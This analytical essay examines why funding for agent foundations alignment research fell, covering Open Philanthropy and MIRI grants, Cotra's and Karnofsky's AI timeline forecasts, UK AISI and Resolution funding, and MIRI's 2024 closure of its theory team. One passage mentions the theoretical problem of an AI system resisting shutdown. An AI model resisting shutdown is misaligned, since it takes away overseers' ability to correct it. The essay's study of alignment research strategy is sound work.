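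The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) offered another route to funding. Its Alignment Project started in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. UK AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* includes information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, and economic and game theory. All of these are mathematical, and game theory is related to MIRI's decision theory.

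UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, of which 101 reached the final stage and 60 succeeded. Total funding had grown to £27 million by then, with £5.6 million of it from OpenAI. The institute gave three examples of winners:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them.
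- Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues, who are economists, are applying the mathematics of incentives and information to AI systems, including the question of what a system should remember or forget.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict the network that training will produce.

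The economists' project is the closest of these to agent foundations because it analyses how a decision-maker responds to rules, but it starts from AI systems that companies deploy rather than a puzzle about ideal reasoning. Silverstein and Ganguli's project ties theory to training, and LawZero's is mainly about designing and building a system. UK AISI's announcement does not divide the money by field, so we cannot work out the share that went to each kind of work from three selected examples.

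Even a small share would matter to so small a field, because the average grant of £450,000 was more than the LTFF's thirteen theory grants of 2022 and early 2023 combined. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, so the opportunity may not last.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, probably does not dislike theory as such, because in 2026 it awarded $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit for alignment theory and experiments. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is firm and the rest depends on hiring and on how much computing the work needs. The firm part alone is more than seven times what Open Philanthropy gave MIRI in four grants.

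Resolution's founders come from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to neural networks. They want a theory that would explain how training shapes what a network learns, and another that would guarantee that a training procedure becomes safe given enough data and training time. In 2016, an Open Philanthropy adviser criticised MIRI for proving only that a procedure would eventually behave well. Resolution also seeks guarantees about eventual behaviour, but for procedures that engineers might use to train real systems. Its founders plan experiments to test whether the results hold when the theorems' assumptions do not.

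In this plan, Resolution lists agent foundations under game theory, beside the study of programs that read each other's code, and expects that some of the field's deep ideas could be applied on top of language models. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo says Resolution offered him a post to do agent foundations research, then withdrew it because his public political opinions might have made it harder to recruit others.

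Resolution has not published how it will divide the money among its areas, and it said the final list of areas would depend on which research directors joined. The grant therefore shows that Coefficient Giving will fund theory that starts from deep learning and will accept some agent foundations as part of it. MIRI had instead asked for support to develop a theory of reasoning first, which engineers would later have to adapt their systems to.

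## The case that shorter timelines left the research no time to pay off

A plan to develop a theory first and adapt AI systems to it afterwards works only if there is time for both. According to the timelines explanation, funders stopped paying for agent foundations because they came to doubt that there was. The argument has four premises, and it fails if any of them is false:

1. Agent foundations needs many years before it can make real AI systems safer.
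2. Funders came to expect transformative AI sooner than they had before.
3. They changed their minds before they stopped paying.
4. They stopped paying because they had changed their minds.

### How long the theory needs

Nobody seems to have published a schedule for agent foundations, but even its defenders expect it to be slow. MIRI took three years to develop logical induction, which was still far from usable. David Manheim, who wrote with Rice about the different arguments for the theory, concedes that money spent on it is unlikely to lead directly to safety within a few years.

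Some of the work takes less time. The LTFF funded six-month theory projects, and one of these could be useful to someone who only wants clearer ideas about agency. The argument from short timelines is strongest against the more ambitious hope of developing a theory exact enough to build a safe system from.

### When the funders' dates moved

The estimate that people usually associate with Open Philanthropy came from a draft report that Ajeya Cotra, then a senior researcher there, posted in September 2020. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, and then when somebody would be able and willing to buy that much. She based several of her estimates of the computation on biology. The lowest of these, about 10²⁸ operations, started from the computation a human brain does while growing up, and the highest, about 10⁴¹, started from the computation done over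 the whole of evolution.

One yardstick in between was a training run of 10³¹ operations. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, so the run would have cost $100 trillion. She expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years, which would cut the cost to about $390 billion by 2040, and better algorithms would lower it further. After weighing the yardsticks against each other, she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. *Biological Anchors* also said the report was likely to affect millions of dollars in funding.

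Two years later, Cotra (2022) moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. She gave seven reasons, roughly in order of importance. The main one was that she had been imagining AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does, and she now thought that AI able to do most machine learning research would be enough, because it would speed up everything after it. Surprisingly fast progress was sixth. The last reason was that a dollar had bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed, a difference equal to about eight years of falling prices.

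Her reasons help separate two explanations that are otherwise hard to distinguish. In 2020 she already thought it 80% likely that scaling up existing machine learning would produce transformative AI, given a large but not astronomical amount of computation, yet her median was still 30 years away. Her timelines then shortened mostly because she reconsidered what AI would have to do. So at least one person at Open Philanthropy already held the view that should make agent foundations look irrelevant, well before she had short timelines.

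Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, changed his estimate later than Cotra did. In December 2025 he compared his old and new views in a reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a post in which Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of letting bad forecasts guide its funding. Karnofsky said the odds he published in November 2021 had been broadly his view for several years.

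| Date | Who | Estimate | Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Karnofsky | More than 10% by 2036 | First grant |
| September 2020 | Cotra | 15% by 2036, 50% by about 2050 | Largest grant under way |
| November 2021 | Karnofsky | At least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 | Last grant about to run out |
| August 2022 | Cotra | 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 | Lapsed about half a year earlier |
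| December 2025 | Karnofsky | More than 50% by about 2031 | None known for almost four years |

The second premise is therefore true, but the size of the change also matters. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers had the most doubt about the theory in the case where deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Suppose the theory is worthless if transformative AI arrives within 20 years and keeps its full value otherwise. Linear interpolation between Cotra's figures gives a 75% chance as of 2020 that transformative AI was more than 20 years away, and a 48% chance as of 2022, so the theory's expected value falls by a little over a third. In the first invented example from earlier, where the chance of having enough time began at 0.6, a fall of that size alone would still leave the grant above every bar in the table.

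If the theory needs only ten years, the same figures give a fall of about an eighth. Cotra's revision could therefore have ended a grant that was already close to the funding bar, but it is too small to have ended one well above it. Karnofsky's present view would have a larger effect, since it leaves less than an even chance of ten more years.

### Which came first

MIRI's last grant ran out about half a year before Cotra published her revision. At that point, the two people at Open Philanthropy with public, dated estimates had median dates for transformative AI of about 2050 and 2060. If staff consulted those estimates when renewal came up, they would have concluded that it was probably 30 or 40 years away, which was plenty of time by the standard of 2016.

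Timelines inside Open Philanthropy had probably shortened before the published estimates did. Cotra described her revision as the sum of fairly gradual changes over two years, so part of the shift had already happened by the time the grant ended. Her colleague Tom Davidson was also building a model of how AI could speed up its own development. Someone who worked on it says that the basic version was running in a spreadsheet by December 2021, about a year before Open Philanthropy published it, and another reply describes its timelines as significantly shorter than Cotra's. This is the best evidence for the third premise. It shows that someone at Open Philanthropy had an argument for earlier dates within weeks of the grant's end, but not that whoever decided about MIRI had seen it or cared about it.

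But people close to Open Philanthropy had been worrying about short timelines for years. When Yudkowsky (2025) repeated his accusation on a second forum, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, the philosopher William MacAskill recalled a "Great AI Timelines Scare of 2017". He said a couple of leading safety researchers had started arguing that advanced AI was five years away, and many others, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff, expected it in 10 to 20 years. MacAskill was recalling this eight years later, but Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, still had the records of an exercise he ran in 2017 with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute. Eight of them drew curves for when they expected artificial general intelligence. Their median dates ran from 2024 to 2079, and the median of those dates was 2034.

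Yet Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI in October 2017, and the grants kept growing until 2020. If it had stopped funding slow theoretical research as soon as its advisers expected AI within 20 years, it would have stopped in 2017. The timelines explanation works only if something changed between 2020 and 2022, and the only public evidence of such a change is part of Cotra's revision and a spreadsheet.

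### What funders have said

No funder seems to have said publicly, in its own words, that it passed over agent foundations because time was short. The closest example is the advisers' judgment in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support* (2016), but that judgment combined a date with a method (deep learning) and accompanied a grant.

Open Philanthropy's silence about timelines is some evidence against the fourth premise, because a shortage of time is an easy reason to give a disappointed applicant. On the invented figures used earlier, a funder who stopped because of timelines would fail to mention them 40% of the time, and a funder who stopped because of poor results 70% of the time. Hearing nothing about timelines then moves even odds to 7 to 4 in favour of poor results. The effect should be smaller here, because Open Philanthropy has given no reason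 at all for the lapse. Its staff could also be reticent on principle. A researcher at a Berkeley centre it had funded once asked a staff member about one of their beliefs, and the staff member declined to answer because they did not want grantees to tailor their opinions to the funder's.

Yudkowsky, by contrast, recalls Open Philanthropy staff telling him that MIRI's chances of funding would depend on views like those of Cotra and her colleague Joe Carlsmith, who had put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. This is the only public account of Open Philanthropy linking its forecasts to MIRI's grants. It runs against the timelines explanation, because Yudkowsky complains that the funder overestimated how far away advanced AI was and how safe it would be. He is remembering a conversation and is not neutral, but he had a strong interest in finding out what the funder wanted.

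Others who knew Open Philanthropy doubt that its median date made much difference to its technical grants. The Berkeley researcher argued that people nearly always prefer to act on early dates, since an early arrival is easier to influence, so a median of 30 years leads to much the same grants as a median of 15. Another commenter estimated that most AI safety money had gone to work aimed at earlier and more dangerous scenarios than "30 years and 10%". Karnofsky says he spent a lot of time between 2016 and 2022 on what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten years, five years or three.

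If that is right, slow theory was always at a disadvantage with this funder, regardless of the latest forecast. This is a weaker version of the timelines explanation, and I think the weakness matters. A constant disadvantage can explain why the grants in 2016 were small, but MIRI had the same disadvantage in 2020, when it received its largest grant.

Karnofsky's account also casts doubt on the claim that shorter timelines led to less funding. He remembers many of the people with the shortest timelines concluding that funders should fund alignment research more aggressively and put less effort into policy. Cotra's list of what her own revision implied did not include dropping theory. In principle, the revision meant moving money from other causes to AI risk, but she noted that a lack of staff to find and assess grants was already a tighter limit than a lack of money. She expected the biggest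 practical effect to be sounding more urgent when she recruited people.

### Manheim's defence

Yudkowsky himself eventually concluded that time was too short for agent foundations to have a significant effect. In 2023 Manheim called this conclusion premature at best. He did not deny that the theory was slow, but he argued that mathematical research on AI safety was worth funding alongside work critical to the coming decade, which he thought it would be foolish to neglect.

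One of his arguments is that theory helps people who work on present systems. He says that many research programmes on machine learning safety investigate problems that theorists identified years earlier, and that theorists' arguments have reached policy discussions at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. He admits that the connections may be more conceptual than direct. Shutdown is a fair example, since theorists were asking how to stop an AI system from resisting it long before anyone could test a model for such resistance. But other people had a decade or more to pick up the questions that theorists raised in the 2000s and early 2010s, and with AI expected in 2031, they would have less time than that to pick up questions raised now.

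His more interesting argument is about when the theory has to be ready. He distinguishes AI that roughly matches people from AI that far exceeds them. He thinks policy, limited deployment and human oversight might be enough to control the first kind, optimistically for a decade or two, but he does not expect them to work on the second. If he is right, the theory isn't needed until some time after transformative AI arrives, and a funder who counts only the years until that arrival underestimates the time left for the research.

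Manheim's argument is weakest on how long the gap would last. Cotra lowered her bar in 2022 because she thought AI could take over AI research. In her illustration, researchers who would otherwise need ten years to get from some starting point to an AI scientist need only one if AI systems make them ten times faster. A decade of comfortable oversight could shrink in the same way unless governments or companies deliberately slowed AI development, so Manheim's extra time depends a good deal on the policies he hopes for.

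He also argued that theory would be a poor use of money if work on language models were short of funds, or if the mathematicians could do that work equally well, but he thought neither was true. He was probably wrong about the money when he wrote, since the LTFF was then raising its funding bar. His claim looks stronger now that EA Funds worries more about a shortage of organisations than of money. A commenter added that mathematical work is extremely cheap, since it needs neither teams of programmers nor much computing. I think that is the strongest point on his side. The LTFF's theory grants were tiny by the standards of a large funder, so such a funder could have paid for theory without choosing it over everything else.

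Lastly, Manheim argued that the work is low-risk because it does less than most safety research to make AI more capable. Another commenter was less sure, and had kept several ideas private for over a year because they seemed useful to people building AI. The commenter pointed out that it is hard to predict which studies of how an ideal planner behaves will help somebody build a better planner.

### If AI systems could finish the work

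Others shared Nesov's view that people could hand unfinished theories to AI systems. When MIRI's team was about to leave, someone helping its members find a new home said he wanted the research to be ready for a possible window of AI-assisted work. In 2022, Cotra thought there might be such a window in the last months or year before more dangerous systems appeared, when fairly limited AI systems could make a lot of progress on alignment.

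The argument depends on which part of the research AI systems can take over. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the theory needs five years to pose the right questions and then fifteen years for the proofs. Transformative AI is eight years away, and in six years AI systems will be able to do the proofs ten times as fast as people. If theorists start now, they finish posing the questions after five years and the proofs are done after about seven and a half, shortly before transformative AI arrives. If the funder waits until the AI systems are available, people finish posing the questions after eleven years, which is too late.

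If the AI systems can also pose the questions ten times as fast, they need two years for the whole theory, so they can start from nothing in year six and finish in year eight. The earlier human work then saves about half a year. So a funder who thinks choosing definitions is the hard part, as MIRI's researchers generally did, has a reason to pay theorists when time is short, but that reason is much weaker for a funder who expects AI systems to be good at that too.

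Manheim objected to this argument when a commenter made it. He expected AI systems that could do this mathematics to be at least as useful for making AI more capable, so he thought they would be a net loss. The example supports his objection. If the same systems also speed up AI development tenfold from year six, the last two years before transformative AI shrink to about ten weeks, and the theory comes too late no matter how early the research began. The argument works only if AI systems help theory more than they help AI development, or if someone holds development back.

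### What a pause would be for

Some people who expect AI soon want governments to stop or slow its development, which would change the case for theory by giving researchers more time. That time makes nobody safer unless somebody uses it well. One critic of MIRI's decision to part with its theorists made this point when the institute turned to campaigning for a halt. Another described the benefit as the length of the delay multiplied by the rate at which researchers learn something useful, which is zero if either is zero. Manheim would also prefer a pause on more capable language models, partly to give people time to work out how to align them, and thinks mathematical approaches could be critical then.

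A funder could accept all this and still put off paying theorists until a pause looks likely, which would save money if a pause never comes. But theorists take years to train, and Open Philanthropy's 2016 review suggests that outsiders without that training will struggle to judge the work. If a two-year pause came suddenly with no one still working in the field, new researchers would spend most of it learning what earlier ones knew. This is a reason to pay a few people to keep working, which would cost little, but not to fund an institute with a budget of $7 million.

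Researchers who run experiments on trained networks would also welcome two extra years from a pause, and they would not have to wait for a theory to mature. A pause is therefore a reason to fund agent foundations only for someone who already believes that its theory is sound and will apply.

### The chance that AI comes late

Even people who expect transformative AI soon usually give some probability to its arriving late. In 2021, Karnofsky estimated a one-in-three chance that it would not arrive by 2100. Cotra's revision lowered the chance of arrival after 2050 from about 50% to 40%, so a theory that could help only after 2050 would have lost a fifth of its expected value. Manheim argues that foundational work is most likely to help if AI arrives late, and that short timelines don't count against theory alone because they make every approach less likely to succeed. He is right that they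 hurt every approach, but a funder compares approaches. If shorter timelines cut the value of a six-month experiment by a tenth and the value of a twenty-year theory by a third, money should still move towards the experiment.

There are two good objections to funding research for the late scenarios. Money spent now has less influence on them, because so much else will happen first. And if AI does come late, later funders, who will probably be richer and better informed, can pay for the theory then. I find the second objection more persuasive, but it holds only if the field can be restarted at will, which is doubtful for the same reason as in a sudden pause. Good Ventures also supplies so much of the money for AI safety that if it doesn't fund a small field, the effect could be close to shutting that field down.

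Karnofsky makes a related argument for his decisions. He says a trader can decide whether to buy a stock and how to protect herself against unwanted risk without an exact forecast of its price. He thinks a funder should likewise look for grants that do well across many possible dates for the arrival of AI. Agent foundations does badly on that test, since it helps mostly if AI arrives late, or if AI systems speed up the research or a pause gives it more time. But a funder applying the test to its grants as a whole would want some whose benefits come late, to balance the many whose benefits come early.

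### What happened in 2025 and 2026

The years since the lapse provide a rough test, because expected dates and funding both kept changing. Karnofsky's median date moved almost thirty years earlier between November 2021 and December 2025. Forecasters outside the field had to revise their expectations more. In 2022 a group of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, expected the largest AI training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, whereas Cotra had predicted in 2020 that one would cost $1 billion by 2025. Jacob Steinhardt, who had commissioned separate forecasts with Open Philanthropy's money, recalls that progress on a test of mathematical problems surprised basically everyone, and that the better forecasters adjusted quickly.

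Some timelines shortened less than others. In the same discussion in December 2025, Matthew Barnett gave a median of around 2045 for transformative AI in Cotra's strict sense, in which the world economy grows about ten times as fast as before. Another participant gave about a 55% chance that by 2037 there would be AI able to kill everyone and run the economy alone, and expected the popular forecasts of 2027 to be much too early. Still, hardly anyone in that discussion defended a date as late as Karnofsky's old one.

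The Alignment Project began funding theory in 2025, and Coefficient Giving made a grant to Resolution in 2026. These grants fit poorly with the timelines explanation. If short timelines had driven money away from slow theory, very little should have been left by then for slow theories of neural networks or for agent foundations.

Defenders of the explanation can reply that there was more money for AI safety of every kind, so theory could grow while its share shrank. Resolution's founders may also expect results within a few years, and AI systems that help with proofs would shorten the work. Karnofsky stopped overseeing the grants in 2022, so his later dates are not necessarily those of the people who now decide on grants. These replies may be right, but each implies that a funder with short timelines can still have a reason to fund theory.

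Funding for agent foundations did not recover in the same way. After the team left MIRI, a small organisation called AFFINE (the Agent Foundations Field Network) applied to SFF on behalf of several former members. One of the people involved said that it received relatively little and that the researchers were still mostly applying for grants individually.

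## Why MIRI closed its agent foundations team in 2024

MIRI's former theorists were applying for grants because MIRI had stopped employing them. That decision is much better documented than Open Philanthropy's, because MIRI's leaders explained their thinking publicly several times between 2020 and 2024, and some of the researchers have given their own accounts.

Nearly all of MIRI's statements come down to the complaint that the work was going too slowly. Research is too slow when it needs more years than the researchers expect to have. If they expect to have forty years and think a theory needs thirty, the work becomes too slow if they discover that it needs fifty, which is the progress explanation, or if they come to expect only ten years, which is the timelines explanation. To tell which explanation applies to MIRI, we need to know which of these estimates changed.

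### The project that "largely failed"

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the programme MIRI began in 2017 and mostly kept private had "largely failed". He was not referring to agent foundations. The programme aimed to find practical new foundations for AI systems that people could align and that would not rely on gradient descent, the repeated small corrections that train a neural network.

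Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the project to make it their main work. Soares did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was flawed, though he still had some hope in the theory. Some staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved to different experiments.

Soares acted partly because he thought the work was moving too slowly, given how hard alignment seemed and how far away he thought artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do most of what people can) might be. He argued that people working to a deadline should drop a slow project and look for one with a real chance of succeeding. So MIRI's leaders had already made this argument about other work before they applied it to agent foundations.

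Work on agent foundations continued, and MIRI named two examples of it as the most interesting public work of the year. One was Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames. The usual model starts with an agent, its environment and a fixed channel through which the agent observes and acts. Garrabrant treated the boundary between agent and environment as depending on how we choose to divide up the world, which suits an agent that is part of its own environment.

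The other was infra-Bayesianism, by Kosoy and Alex Appel, which deals with a learner whose hypotheses may all be false. An ordinary Bayesian learner has good guarantees only if one of its hypotheses is true, which is unlikely for a machine much smaller than the world it is learning about. An infra-Bayesian learner can use a hypothesis that describes only part of what happens, and it picks the action with the best worst-case result over everything the hypothesis leaves open. Kosoy and Appel also published a revised version of the draft that had divided Open Philanthropy's reviewers in 2016.

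When a forum reader took the December 2020 update to mean that MIRI was giving up its approach to agent foundations, an employee replied that it was scaling back only the directions it had begun in 2017. The reader explained that he had used "agent foundations" broadly, to mean any research towards a basic understanding of agency. That was reasonable, since MIRI had also described the 2017 programme as a search for new foundations. But MIRI had not given up on its theorists in December 2020, a year before the last grant ran out, so Open Philanthropy had no such judgment from the institute at that point.

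### Shrinking hopes from 2022 to 2024

In 2021 and 2022 MIRI gave agent foundations small-scale support while its leaders looked for better plans. Rob Bensinger, a MIRI staff member, described the rule it was following in late 2022, giving his own view with input from colleagues. MIRI had no plan of its own for solving alignment. It made sure that any idea with "even a tiny scrap of hope" got funding if other donors had not already covered it, and it would put everything it had into an idea that offered significant hope. Several lines of research met the lower standard, but none met the higher one. Bensinger thought MIRI was as good a place as any to host the ones that met the lower standard. Garrabrant and Demski could therefore keep their jobs without persuading MIRI that they would succeed.

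In October 2023 Malo Bourgon became MIRI's chief executive. Soares, his predecessor, wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he had seen few hopeful paths. In January 2024 Bourgon published a new strategy that would probably put policy and communications before research. He gave several reasons, which don't all support the same explanation for the fall in funding.

One reason was lack of time. Bourgon wrote that MIRI had become more pessimistic about technical work succeeding unless governments first gave the field more years. He also reported a poll from autumn 2023 in which most of MIRI's researchers estimated when AGI would arrive, using a definition from the forecasting site Metaculus. The median answer was nine years (about 2032) and the mean was 14.6. Most said less than ten years, and one said 52. If ten people answered, the other nine averaged a little over ten years,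 so the 52-year estimate accounts for most of the gap between the median and the mean.

The poll shows what the researchers expected in 2023 but not how much their expectations had changed. Bourgon's description suggests a modest shift. He wrote that MIRI already had short timelines, and that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were more impressive than some of the staff had expected, made some of them even more pessimistic. They worried that somebody might build a catastrophically dangerous AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms. That would leave less time for agent foundations and also make it less applicable, because engineers would have little chance to use an exact theory to build a different kind of system.

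Another reason was lack of progress. Bourgon wrote that the world understood far less than it needed to about how to align very capable AI, and that nobody had made much headway relative to that need, "including at MIRI". He also thought most of the field worked on topics that missed the main difficulties, so his criticism was not specific to agent foundations.

Soares and Yudkowsky also thought, largely apart from any concern about timelines, that people at their present level of intelligence should not attempt alignment at all. They wanted researchers to find ways of enhancing human intelligence, for example by running copies of human minds on computers, and to leave alignment to the smarter people who would result. In the three-factor model used earlier, this view gives soundness a very low value. It also explains why MIRI could campaign for a halt to AI development and still part with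 its theorists. Manheim wanted a pause partly so that researchers could work out how to align AI, whereas Soares and Yudkowsky wanted the extra time mainly for enhancing human intelligence. One critic replied that even on their plan, the smarter successors would benefit from having as much earlier work as possible.

MIRI also closed the team because it had turned to public outreach and policy work, a reason that fits none of the three explanations. ChatGPT had made politicians and the public more willing to hear about extinction, and Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* drew more readers in its first week than anything else on the magazine's site. Bourgon went to a U.S. Senate forum that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking attendees for their probability of an AI doomsday. Bourgon still thought that policy work was very unlikely to save the world, but that every other plan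 he knew of was even less likely to.

Bourgon included a note from a colleague who disagreed with the order of priorities and thought research was MIRI's greater advantage over the medium to long term. The colleague suggested that MIRI draw on its experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks that regulators could use for safety standards. That would have given the theorists work within the new strategy, perhaps on a shorter schedule.

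### The closure and the alternatives

In April 2024, MIRI told its newsletter subscribers that it was still supporting various technical research programmes, although it doubted that humanity would solve alignment in time (MIRI, 2024). Two months later, it announced that the agent foundations team would leave. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but as AI systems improved quickly, they had grown increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes" and had turned to other priorities.

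Senior staff had considered changing what the team worked on, which suggests that the leaders objected to the subject more than to the people. They had also considered fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity receives and administers money for a separate group. The theorists would have run their own affairs, and MIRI would have held funds that it could spend only on them, as it already did for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" and said that parting ways made the most sense, but did not explain why it rejected sponsorship.

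In the discussion under the announcement, a reader asked why MIRI would not at least sponsor the research. Bensinger answered that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders did not have "enough aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves. He said he was glad, on balance, that the field existed, and that MIRI was open to alignment work that was promising and a good fit, whether it would be useful with a pause or without one.

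His answer is vaguer than the announcement, because shorter timelines, lack of progress, or language models could each make a person lose hope in a theory. He also leaves unclear whether the leaders had less hope than before or now needed more than the small amount that had been enough in 2022.

| Date | Reason given by MIRI or its staff | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | The 2017 programme is too slow for the time left | Timelines and progress, but about a different programme |
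| Late 2022 | No line of research offers significant hope | Mostly progress |
| January 2024 | Technical work may not bear fruit unless policy buys time | Timelines |
| January 2024 | The field, MIRI included, has made little progress relative to the need | Progress |
| January 2024 | AGI may need few or no new algorithms | Timelines and applicability |
| January 2024 | Politicians and the public are willing to listen | None of the three, since it concerns a better use of MIRI's effort |
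| June 2024 | Agent foundations is unlikely to give significant results in time | Timelines |
| June 2024 | The leaders lack enough hope in agent foundations | Any of the three |
| December 2024 | Alignment research has gone far too slowly to prevent disaster | Progress and timelines |

MIRI's stated reason for closing this team in particular was short timelines. That is a kind reason to give departing colleagues, so it deserves some skepticism, but less than it would from most employers, because MIRI's leaders were often blunt in public. Soares had called his own favourite project a failure, although that is easier to say about one's own work than about someone else's.

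Still, MIRI's timelines were already short in 2020, and it kept the team for another three and a half years. In 2023, GPT-4 arrived and people started listening to MIRI's warnings. If they had ignored the warnings, I suspect MIRI would have kept hosting a few theorists who still had a little hope, because it had nothing better to do. If AGI had seemed forty years away, MIRI would have had much less reason to drop research for a campaign. Short timelines made the theory less useful and the campaign more urgent. They were therefore a necessary cause of the closure and probably the main one, though the political opening was also necessary.

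The same argument doesn't directly apply to Open Philanthropy. It wasn't choosing between theory and a campaign of its own, and it had ended its funding more than a year before either change.

### Was money a constraint?

MIRI generally aims to keep at least two years of spending in reserve (MIRI, 2024). When the team was leaving in 2024, MIRI expected its reserves to fall below that level, but low spending and a good year for its investments left it with roughly two years' worth at the end of the year (MIRI, 2024). The leaders who decided about the team therefore thought MIRI was about to miss its target, and they wanted to hire for communications and policy.

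If five theorists each cost $250,000 a year including overheads (an invented figure), keeping the team would have cost $1.25 million a year and cut the reserves from just over two years of spending to about 1.8. A cautious charity would notice that drop, but would not be forced to close anything because of it.

MIRI's rejection of fiscal sponsorship is better evidence that its budget was not the only problem, because the arrangement would have cost it little beyond some administration. The theorists would have depended on donations made for their work.

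There is also no sign that MIRI dropped the theory to please donors. MIRI thought its new strategy might attract more support than its old research, because the case for the strategy was simpler and less technical, but it also thought the opposite might happen. It did not know how many of the people who had funded alignment research in 2019 would fund policy work. Its leaders' attention and enthusiasm were probably scarcer than money. In late 2025 a MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, said that projects there pretty much only have a chance when somebody with a clear vision owns them. By 2024 the two people who had sponsored the theorists no longer believed in the work enough to own it.

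### The researchers' accounts

Demski (2024) wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* a little over a month after he lost his job, and said MIRI had eliminated the team as part of its change of strategy. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year taking part in the decision process, then applying for grants and looking for work. So MIRI was probably deliberating while it was telling its subscribers that technical research would continue.

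He had no funding yet. He opened a page on Patreon, a site where supporters pay a creator monthly, and hoped to avoid repeatedly justifying his work in grant applications. The highest tier was initially $50 a month, so he would have needed about 170 supporters at that level to earn $100,000 a year. Commenters urged him to add higher tiers, and somebody soon signed up for $500.

Demski did not dispute MIRI's timelines. Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly the same work, so some of his former colleagues evidently thought it was worth funding. His main programme was "tiling agents", a continuation of the older work on Vingean reflection. It is about when an agent that can modify itself will preserve some property that matters for safety. He also wants to use the results to help people judge when they can justifiably trust an AI system.

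Demski criticized MIRI's secrecy. It had kept most of its research private by default, partly because it feared helping people build dangerous AI. Demski agreed that some work should stay private, but he felt burned out by the secrecy. There was always an idea that something would happen if the researchers found something good enough, but he never knew what. He also thought secrecy slowed research down a lot because hardly anyone outside MIRI could respond to it, though he noted that some people at MIRI believed the opposite.

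Kosoy was harsher in a comment on Wentworth's essay about streetlighting. She credited MIRI with founding the field and thanked it for supporting her. But she thought MIRI had suffered from being an echo chamber, deferring too much to its founders' ideas, being poorly organised, and neglecting earlier research such as learning theory, complexity theory and control theory. She had mostly kept quiet about this before because MIRI paid her, although nobody there had pressed her to.

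If Demski and Kosoy are right, MIRI itself was partly responsible for the slow progress its leaders complained about. A theory that needed thirty years there might need fewer in a more open group that knew the relevant mathematics. Lack of progress at MIRI would then be a reason to fund the work elsewhere rather than stop funding it. Demski and Kosoy both had an interest in this view, since Demski was raising money and Kosoy has her own research programme, but they also knew the work first-hand.

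Kosoy also wrote that when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that any approach of this kind was doomed. She thought MIRI's extreme pessimism also put people off such work because, if MIRI was right, humanity was doomed whatever anyone did, so they might as well assume it was wrong and work on something else.

People do reason as Kosoy described. In one online exchange, a commenter argued that MIRI had plenty of money and had stopped all funding of safety research, so its judgment ought to count when people discuss other neglected approaches. The commenter overstated what MIRI had done. The other person agreed that MIRI's old research was unlikely to yield much, but refused to say the same of all agent foundations work. His counterexamples included natural abstraction and singular learning theory, the mathematics that Timaeus applies to neural networks. Neither was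 speaking for a funder, and no funder seems to have said that it turned theorists down because MIRI had given up. The effect Kosoy describes is plausible for small donors after 2021. It would be larger if many people had misread Soares's 2020 remark as a verdict on agent foundations.

### Looking for a new home

Not everyone who tried to help the theorists regretted the separation. One had written an open letter against it but did not publish it, because the team persuaded him that it would be healthier on its own. It could raise money, set its agenda and control its budget, whereas staying at MIRI meant working in an organisation with little hope for the work. Another commenter thought both sides would benefit, because MIRI could take political risks without embarrassing the researchers, and the researchers could apply to funders who disliked MIRI's politics.

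The practical obstacle was that the theorists had not agreed on a leader or an agenda. The letter's writer, who was helping them find a sponsor, expected that an umbrella organisation for individual researchers would work best in the short term. A second supporter saw no need for a common agenda and preferred to let any cooperation develop on its own. That is a sensible way to do exploratory mathematics, but it leaves a funder to assess several separate projects with nobody in charge of them.

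AFFINE was the attempt to provide an umbrella organisation. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $165,000 for its technical research and $79,000 for algorithm design. The total of $244,000 would pay two researchers about $120,000 each for a year. In the same round, the fund recommended more than twice as much, $593,000, for the research programme of Sam Eisenstat, who had worked on agent foundations at MIRI. It named MIRI as the charity that would receive half of that money, so MIRI was willing to handle money for one theorist a year after it had turned down the arrangement for the whole team.

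| Recipient in SFF's 2025 round | Recommended amount |
|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 |
| AFFINE, two grants | $244,000 |
| David Lorell, who works with Wentworth | $230,000 |
| James Payor | $202,000 |
| CORAL, Kosoy's laboratory | $140,000 |
| Total | $1,667,000 |

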